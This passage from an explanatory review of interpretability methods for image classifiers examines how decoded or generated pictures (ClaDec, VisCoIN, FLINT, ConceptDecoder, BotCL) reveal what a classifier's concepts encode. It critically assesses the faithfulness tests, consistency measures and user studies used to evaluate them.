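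Only 11.88% of the concepts were above average on both interpretability and steerability. Because the cut-offs are averages, the other 88% could still be useful. Separately, 26.4% were above average on interpretability and 54.6% on steerability. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 14.4% to be above average on both. A concept that is easy to name from photographs is therefore no more likely than others to produce a clear change in a generated picture.

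Kulkarni and colleagues improved both scores by discarding weak concepts and adding new ones trained to match a list of named concepts. This gives up some of the main advantage of unsupervised discovery, since the new concepts can only represent properties on the list.

### Building a generator for another network

An ordinary classifier rarely comes with a diffusion model that can decode its activations into images, but researchers can train one without class or concept labels. They run images through the fixed classifier, save the activations, and train the diffusion model to recover each image from its activations.

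In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) first learned concepts from the activations of DINOv3, a general-purpose network rather than a classifier, and later decoded them into images. They trained one diffusion model, called a ConceptDecoder, on artificial faces and another on satellite images. Training each to produce 256-by-256-pixel images took about three and a half days on four A100 graphics processors. For microscope images of tissue, they used an existing diffusion model built for UNI2, another general-purpose network.

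To change a concept with direction v, they calculate its current value a(z) in the embedding z, choose a target value a*, and compute

z* = z + (a* − a(z)) v / ‖v‖²

If v = (3, 4) and z = (1, 1), the current value is 3 + 4 = 7. To raise it to 32, the formula adds 25 × (3, 4)/25 = (3, 4) to z, which gives (4, 5). The new value is 12 + 20 = 32. Dividing by ‖v‖² makes the edit reach the target regardless of the length of v. The ConceptDecoder then draws one picture with a high value and another with a low value.

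The reconstructions were far from exact. When Meissen and colleagues fed the generated pictures back into DINOv3, the new embeddings had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.746 for faces (an angle of about 42 degrees) and 0.844 for satellite images, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A small edit to one concept could easily be smaller than this error, so, as with VisCoIN, it is better to compare the pictures generated with and without the edit.

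To find out whether the pictures made concepts easier to name, the researchers asked a vision-language model, GPT-4.1, to label them. It saw photographs with the concept alongside examples without it. GPT-4.1 then had to use each label to predict which of a new set of images activated the concept. The table gives the F1 scores, in percent, where random guessing would score 50:

| Examples without the concept | Faces | Tissue | Satellite images |
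|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 67.8 | 67.3 |
| Random photographs | 65.9 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Generated pictures | 67.2 | 60.5 | 65.2 |

In the last row, the examples with the concept were also generated. The generated pictures helped a little with faces and made the labels worse on the other two collections. The benefit for faces depended on the language model. With Qwen3, generated pictures scored 64.7% and random photographs 66.9%.

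Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of concept each collection contains. A generator can remove glasses from a face without changing anything else, but removing "open water" from a satellite image means replacing most of the scene, and it isn't clear what should take its place. The same problem would arise with CLIP's crash concept.

They also mention earlier systems that generate altered images for supervised classifiers, including a diffusion-based one for tissue images. They describe that system as looking for changes in tissue structure that drive a prediction, so like StylEx, it starts from the classifier's output rather than its hidden layers.

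### What a classifier's decoder would need

Sharma's aircraft classifier already has a dictionary. To combine the two stages, it would also need a diffusion model that takes the classifier's 37,632 activations as input, 768 at each of 49 positions. These activations would indicate roughly where each part of the aircraft belongs, which a single embedding does less directly. But the whole aircraft collection has only 10,000 photographs, while Meissen and colleagues had about 76,000 artificial faces for training.

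The activations may also be harder to turn back into pictures than CLIP's. Captions can describe almost anything in a scene, so training on them encourages CLIP to encode the weather, the setting and the style of the picture. An aircraft classifier is trained only to separate the 70 families, so its activations may leave out details such as the colour of the sky, which the diffusion model would then have to fill in.

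The first stage removes several difficulties that affected pixel decoders. The sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't depend on the number of classes or the image's resolution, and a concept can respond to a wheel wherever it appears, without having to specify the wheel's position for a decoder. These differences probably help explain why dictionaries can have tens of thousands of entries, when BotCL's training failed at 300. But nobody can inspect every concept in such a large dictionary by hand, and some versions waste most of their capacity. In one test with CLIP, Kulkarni and colleagues found that 52,965 of 65,536 concepts never became active, although a Matryoshka version had only four inactive concepts.

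Varied photographs are a problem for the generator. A decoder for an ImageNet classifier would have to generate images of all 1,000 classes, in any setting, from activations that existing generators may not be able to take as input. Meissen and colleagues found training a model for each collection resource-intensive and suggest adapting large general-purpose generators such as Qwen-Image or FLUX. These can already generate a wide range of subjects, but someone would still have to connect them to the classifier's activations. VisCoIN's translator makes this kind of connection, but its designers struggled to build one for diffusion models.

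## Do the decoded images show what the classifier uses?

A decoder learns what pictures usually look like, so it can draw details that the activations don't contain. Suppose a classifier's last layer has discarded the colour of a bird's legs, but almost every training photograph of a bird with the same head and wings shows black legs. The decoder will draw black legs, and they will usually be correct. Someone looking at the picture could easily conclude that the layer had kept the leg colour, when the decoder inferred it from the rest of the bird.

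Even a detail that comes from the activations may not affect the prediction. For example, a layer's activations can encode the colour of the sky even if the later layers don't use it. To show that a classifier uses a detail, researchers have to establish both that the activations encode it and that the prediction depends on it.

### Comparing the decoder with a matched autoencoder

Schneider and Vlachos built ClaDec, short for "classifier-decoder", to separate what a layer has lost from what the decoder gets wrong. They freeze a trained classifier, take the activations L(x) of one layer, and train a decoder D to rebuild the image from them. Then they train an ordinary autoencoder of the same architecture as a reference. Its encoder E has the same layers as the classifier, but it learns only to help its own decoder, D′, rebuild the image. The two losses are

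ClaDec: Σᵢ (xᵢ − D(L(x))ᵢ)²

Reference: Σᵢ (xᵢ − D′(E(x))ᵢ)²

where i runs over the pixels. Neither loss uses class labels.

The viewer compares the original picture with ClaDec's version and the reference's. In photographs of handbags, for example, fine textures were missing from both decoded versions, so their absence doesn't show whether the classifier uses them. Shades of grey appeared in the reference's version but not in ClaDec's, so Schneider and Vlachos attribute that loss to the classifier.

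They justify the comparison with a simple linear case. Each image consists of two unrelated numbers, with variances of 9 and 1, and the encoder can keep only one. The autoencoder keeps the number that varies more and replaces the other with its average, which gives an average squared error of 1. If the class depends only on the number that varies less, a classifier keeps that one instead, and the error rises to 9. ClaDec's image is then less accurate overall but more accurate for the number that determines the class.

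To check whether this holds for real networks, Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on the decoded pictures alone. They used two standard architectures, VGG-11 and ResNet-10, and three collections of small images: MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-100. These are the results for ResNet-10 on CIFAR-100:

| Layer, counted from the output | Error of ClaDec's pictures | Error of the reference's pictures | Accuracy when trained on ClaDec's (%) | Accuracy when trained on the reference's (%) |
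|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.071 | 38.9 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.002 | 60.2 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 60.1 | 58.3 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 60.7 | 59.2 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

At the second layer from the output, ClaDec's pictures had more than 20 times the error of the reference's, but a classifier trained on them was seven percentage points more accurate than one trained on the reference's. With VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, the advantage was five to seven points at every layer but the last. The last layer is an exception, probably because it has only 100 numbers, one for each class, and its decoded pictures are blurry. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the two classifiers' accuracies differed by at most 1.2 points.

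This is good evidence that ClaDec's pictures preserve information about the class, but it is less surprising than it looks because the classifier's layers learned from class labels and the autoencoder's didn't. It doesn't show which visible details carry the information.

### When the subtraction is valid

The comparison assumes that the two decoders have the same weaknesses, so they need the same architecture and training images. The reference must also show the detail in question. On CIFAR-100, it loses so much detail that, according to Schneider and Vlachos, people can easily see only coarse differences in shape and colour. On MNIST, it is nearly perfect for every layer but the last, so a viewer can usually compare ClaDec's picture directly with the original.

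Details missing from a decoded image are better evidence of what the classifier uses than details that appear only after decoding. One CIFAR-100 photograph shows a palm tree on a white beach. In the image decoded from the last layer, the sky is still blue, but greenery has replaced the sand. The reference stayed fairly similar to the original, so the classifier had probably discarded the sand. The greenery doesn't necessarily represent anything in the classifier. The decoder had to put something under the tree, and plants may have been what most often appeared there in its training photographs.

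In another example, the classifier mislabelled a photograph of a Black girl, and the picture decoded from its last layer showed a white woman. The change from girl to woman probably reflects the classifier's mistake, since CIFAR-100 has a class for each. But CIFAR-100 has no classes for skin colour, so the lighter skin may come from the decoder, reflecting the people who appeared most often in its training images.

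When Schneider and Vlachos decoded clothing pictures from only about 2% of a layer's activations, some were faint overlays of trainers and trousers, because those activations didn't distinguish the two. VisCoIN's pictures are sharp, so this kind of ambiguity doesn't show in them. A reference would therefore matter even more for VisCoIN, but Parekh and colleagues don't report one. A matched reference would keep the same generator and train a new encoder, only for reconstruction, to supply its latent vectors.

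### A layer can contain details that the classifier ignores

Schneider and Vlachos also decoded classifiers at different stages of training. The errors are on a different scale from those in the previous table:

| Passes through the training data | Classifier's accuracy (%) | Error of ClaDec's pictures | Error of the reference's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.45 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 50.6 | 6.42 | 3.30 |
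| 4 | 88.5 | 6.61 | 3.30 |
| 16 | 90.2 | 6.23 | 3.33 |
| 64 | 90.4 | 6.08 | 3.34 |

The decoded images were closest to the originals when the classifier was untrained and no more accurate than chance on ten classes. Its random layers scramble each image but roughly preserve the distances between images, and a decoder can learn to undo much of the scrambling. Training the classifier removes some of the information the decoder uses.

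An untrained classifier doesn't recognise a handbag by its handle, but the decoder can still draw the handle. So a detail in ClaDec's picture shows only that the classifier could have used it. A missing detail is stronger evidence that the classifier doesn't use it, because later layers can't use information that an earlier layer has removed, at least in networks without connections that skip the layer. But the layer may still contain the detail in a form that the decoder failed to learn.

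To test whether the decoded images reflect what matters to the classifier, Schneider and Vlachos covered part of each image with a grey square, trying 16 positions. They decoded the image with and without the square and measured how much the decoded image changed in the covered area. If the decoded images reflect what matters, covering the area with the largest change should hurt the classifier's predictions the most.

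For VGG-11 on FashionMNIST, using the last layer, covering the most-changed area left the classifier with lower accuracy (78.3%) than covering the least-changed area (90.7%). With Grad-CAM, a common method for marking influential regions, accuracy was 85.9% whether the most or least influential area was covered, because this layer no longer has separate positions to mark.

The test failed for some earlier layers. At the fifth layer from the output of ResNet-10, on the CIFAR images, accuracy was 46.6% with the most-changed area covered and 45.3% with the least-changed area covered. Covering the most-changed area should have lowered accuracy more. Early layers preserve nearly everything in the image, so the decoder reproduces the grey square. The decoded image then changes most where grey contrasts most with the original, which may be an empty white background.

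### Pictures that only the classifier can read

A decoder can also learn directly from the classifier's response to its pictures. Schneider and Vlachos tried this by changing ClaDec's loss to

(1 − α) × reconstruction loss + α × classification loss

where the classification loss is low when the frozen classifier assigns the decoded picture to the correct class. For VGG-11, the results were:

| α | Reconstruction loss | Classification loss | Accuracy of a new classifier trained on the pictures (%) |
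|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 4.40 | 88.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 0.75 | 90.1 |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 0.03 | 90.3 |
| 1 | 285.5 | 0.00 | 90.3 |

With α at 0.9, the pictures were only slightly less accurate and the classifier recognised them much more reliably. With α at 1, when reconstruction no longer counted, the classifier was almost certain of the correct class but people couldn't recognise the objects. Between these values, the pictures became more alike, with handbag handles, for instance, converging on a standard shape.

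Schneider and Vlachos consider the pictures with a higher α more faithful to the classifier, since new classifiers trained on them perform better. But the decoder's training loss includes a term for how well the classifier recognizes the class in its pictures, so the decoder may add evidence for the class beyond what the layer's activations specified. VisCoIN's training includes a very similar term, which matters for its main test of faithfulness.

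### VisCoIN's faithfulness test

The test measures what happens to the prediction when the concepts that an explanation names disappear from the picture. Parekh and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. Compute the concepts for a photograph and record the predicted class, c.
2. Decode them into a picture, x′, and run the whole system on x′ to get the probability of c.
3. Set every concept whose relevance exceeds a threshold to zero.
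4. Decode again and measure the probability of c for the new picture, x′₋.

The faithfulness score for the photograph is

FF(x) = g(x′)_c − g(x′₋)_c

where g is VisCoIN's own predictor. If the probability of "Bronzed Cowbird" is 0.70 for the first picture and 0.45 for the second, the score is 0.25. Parekh and colleagues report the median over 1,000 test photographs. As a control, they also removed the same number of VisCoIN's concepts at random. With a relevance threshold of 0.1, the scores were:

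| Photographs | VisCoIN | VisCoIN, random removal | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.267 | 0.030 | 0.254 | 0.091 |
| Birds | 0.251 | 0.034 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |
| Cars | 0.161 | 0.035 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

On the birds, VisCoIN's score is more than 60 times FLINT's. Parekh and colleagues conclude that VisCoIN's concepts are much more faithful on complex datasets. The figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because FLINT's score could hardly fall.

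The probability can't drop by more than its starting value. When Parekh and colleagues ran each system on its own decoded bird pictures, VisCoIN's predictions were 58% accurate and FLINT's were 4.5% accurate. If FLINT's decoded cowbird starts with a probability of 0.004, the score can't exceed 0.004, even if removing the concepts makes the cowbird disappear completely. FLINT may still have needed those concepts to classify the original photograph, which it does without using the decoder.

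The results for faces fit this explanation. With only two classes, a blurry picture can still get a substantial probability for the right one. FLINT scored almost as high as VisCoIN on faces, and scored higher at a threshold of 0.2 (0.201 versus 0.171).

Parekh and colleagues also set every bird concept to zero and then added the most active ones in steps, decoding and classifying the picture each time. The area under the resulting accuracy curve was 0.407 for VisCoIN and 0.042 for FLINT. This test has the same problem. If the area is the average accuracy along the curve, VisCoIN averages about 70% of its final accuracy and FLINT about 93%, so most of the gap would come from how recognisable the complete pictures are.

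A fairer comparison would divide each drop by its starting probability and leave out pictures the system can't recognise to begin with. Running the original classifier f on the pictures would also help, because the published scores come from g and are only indirect evidence about f, which VisCoIN is meant to explain.

### What the classifier-agreement loss contributes

VisCoIN's training penalises decoded pictures that the original classifier assigns to a different class from the photograph. FLINT has no such penalty. Parekh and colleagues varied its weight on the birds and measured faithfulness at a threshold of 0.2:

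| Weight of the agreement loss | Faithfulness | LPIPS | Mean squared error | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.520 | 0.142 | 13.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.545 | 0.161 | 15.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.607 | 0.192 | 8.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.634 | 0.209 | 11.54 |

Without the agreement loss, VisCoIN scored 0.001, slightly below FLINT's 0.002 at the same threshold. The concepts still had to predict the class and the generator was the same, so neither is enough for a high score. The test therefore largely measures whether training has made the decoded pictures recognisable to the classifier.

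Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increased faithfulness by more than half but made the pictures noticeably less like the originals. Raising it further to 0.5 added almost nothing to faithfulness and worsened LPIPS again. Parekh and colleagues suggest that a high weight pushes the generator to draw spurious features that the classifier responds to and to depict the actual bird less accurately. Something similar happened to ClaDec's pictures as α approached 1, although VisCoIN's pictures still look like birds because its generator is fixed. The researchers chose 0.1 because they wanted viewers to recognise the original photograph.

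The score also depends on the generator. On the faces, replacing StyleGAN2-ADA with ProgressiveGAN raised faithfulness from 0.171 to 0.370 with almost no change in accuracy. Without a support code, the concepts control the whole image, so removing them probably changes more of it.

The comparison with random removal is more informative because it uses the same trained system and the same starting pictures. On the birds, removing the relevant concepts lowered the probability by 0.251, compared with 0.034 for random ones. So the relevance scores identify concepts that change the picture in ways that affect g's output. But some of this gap may arise because a concept needs a high activation to have a high relevance, while a random selection can include concepts that are already at or near zero. Choosing random concepts with activations similar to those of the relevant ones would be a stricter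 control.

The test also removes many concepts at once. On average, about 27 have a relevance above 0.2 for each bird species, and more must pass the threshold of 0.1. We can't tell from a large combined drop whether any single concept shown to a viewer, such as the red eye, had much effect.

### Does a concept change every picture in the same way?

For a decoded picture to explain a concept, turning the concept up should have a similar effect on different photographs. Parekh and colleagues tested this by taking 100 photographs that strongly activate a concept and generating two pictures from each. In one, they set the concept to twice the highest activation found among the photographs. In the other, they set it to zero. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of picture apart and tested it on pictures made from other photographs. These are the average accuracies over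 all concepts, in percent, where guessing would score 50:

| Photographs | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 85.5 | 82.6 | 57.0 |
| Birds | 85.0 | 72.6 | 55.6 |
| Cars | 82.7 | 70.0 | 54.9 |

VisCoIN's concepts also varied less, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points on the birds, compared with 18 for FLINT. When Parekh and colleagues used three times the highest activation instead of twice, VisCoIN's bird score rose to 93.4% and FLINT's to 76.4%. On the small clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, FLINT scored slightly higher, at 96.2% compared with 94.3% for VisCoIN.

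The linear classifier receives 512 averages from a middle layer of f, the classifier being explained, rather than pixels. VisCoIN's concept network takes part of its input from the same layer. A change could therefore be consistent in f's features without being obvious to a person. Testing on f's features also gives VisCoIN an advantage, because its agreement loss uses f to train the pictures.

A high score also doesn't mean that the concept represents a single property. With ProgressiveGAN, the face concepts scored 93.8% on average, though one of them added both a smile and long hair. The test doesn't check whether the concepts differ from one another, so if every concept made the picture brighter in the same way, each could score 100%. DISSECT's distinctness test would catch that, because it measures whether a network can identify which concept produced a change.

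For the birds, Parekh and colleagues added a test based on 312 attributes that people had labelled in the photographs. They trained a separate ResNet50 to estimate the probability of each attribute. For each concept, they took test photographs of the species for which it was most relevant and again generated one picture without the concept and one with it exaggerated. They counted how often each attribute's probability rose by more than a set amount, then used the attribute with the highest count as the concept's score. The averages, in percent of photographs, were:

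| Required rise in probability | VisCoIN | FLINT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.7 | 56.6 |
| 0.1 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
| 0.2 | 41.7 | 18.8 |

This is better evidence that the changes are visible, because they were measured with a different network, which had learned properties that people had named. Under the strictest requirement, though, even the most affected attribute changed in fewer than half of the photographs.

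Choosing the best of 312 attributes after seeing the results also inflates the scores. Suppose a concept has no real effect, but each attribute's probability rises enough by chance in 10% of cases, independently of the others. With 30 photographs, about the number of test images per species, the best attribute would usually reach at least 27%. Parekh and colleagues could have measured this effect by moving the latent vectors in random directions, but they don't report doing so. The same selection inflates FLINT's scores, so VisCoIN's lead over FLINT is more meaningful than either method's absolute scores.

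### What people were asked to judge

None of these tests shows whether a person can understand the concepts. Parekh and colleagues named VisCoIN's concepts themselves. They did not compare its pictures with written descriptions in a study, which they left for future work.

Parekh and colleagues ran a small user study for FLINT. They showed 20 people ten concepts from the QuickDraw sketches, each with a written description. Forty percent of the descriptions were deliberately wrong. For every class in which a concept mattered, participants saw the three sketches that activated it most and the optimised images made from them. They then judged whether the description matched the patterns in the optimised images.

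Participants agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and disagreed with the wrong ones 83.7% of the time, so they could usually match a pattern to a description. Writing their own descriptions would have been harder, and the researchers had chosen both the concepts and the descriptions. The images came from activation maximisation, so the study doesn't test FLINT's decoder.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger user study for BotCL, with 20 people for each MNIST concept and 30 for each bird concept. Participants saw images with the concept's attention map, which marks the regions where BotCL detected the concept. They chose phrases for the marked regions from a fixed list, or "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent. For comparison, the researchers marked some regions by hand and others by random scribbling.

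The concept discovery rate is the share of responses other than "None of them". Concept consistency is the share of pairs of participants who gave exactly the same answer:

| Images | Regions | Concept discovery rate | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Marked by hand | 1.000 | 0.838 |
| | BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 |
| | Random | 0.122 | 0.163 |
| Birds | Marked by hand | 0.949 | 0.595 |
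| | BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 |
| | Random | 0.212 | 0.198 |

On the birds, BotCL came close to the hand-marked regions on both measures. But a third measure, which is lower when people describe different concepts differently, was 0.549 for BotCL, 0.512 for the hand-marked regions and 0.574 for the random regions. People recognised something in most of the bird concepts, but their descriptions barely differed from one concept to another.

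BotCL's participants judged attention maps, not decoded images. A map can highlight a bird's head without showing whether the concept responds to the head's colour, its shape or the beak. The version of BotCL used for birds has no decoder to help settle this.

People have judged generated pictures in other studies, including StylEx's, but StylEx's coordinates belong to the generator rather than to the classifier's hidden layers. In ClaDec's study, which is closer to the question here, Schneider and Vlachos showed 59 people pairs of FashionMNIST pictures, each an original and a version decoded from the second-to-last layer of VGG-11. Most of the participants had never heard of this kind of network. They described in their own words what the AI had kept and what it had lost.

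Of the 295 answers, 66% mentioned the overall shape, usually to say that it was preserved. Colour or shade appeared in 29%, pattern or texture in 24%, and a logo or brand name in 15%. The instructions mentioned shape, texture and grey tone, which may have prompted some of these answers. Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the answers to be valid descriptions of visible differences.

These participants looked at a whole layer, not individual concepts. Schneider and Vlachos also chose a dataset on which the reference was close to the original, then left out the reference pictures to keep the task simple. One participant wrote that the AI "preserves the shape, but erases the patterns and also the zipper", turning a sweater into a shirt. Without the reference, that person couldn't tell whether the classifier or the decoder had erased the zipper.
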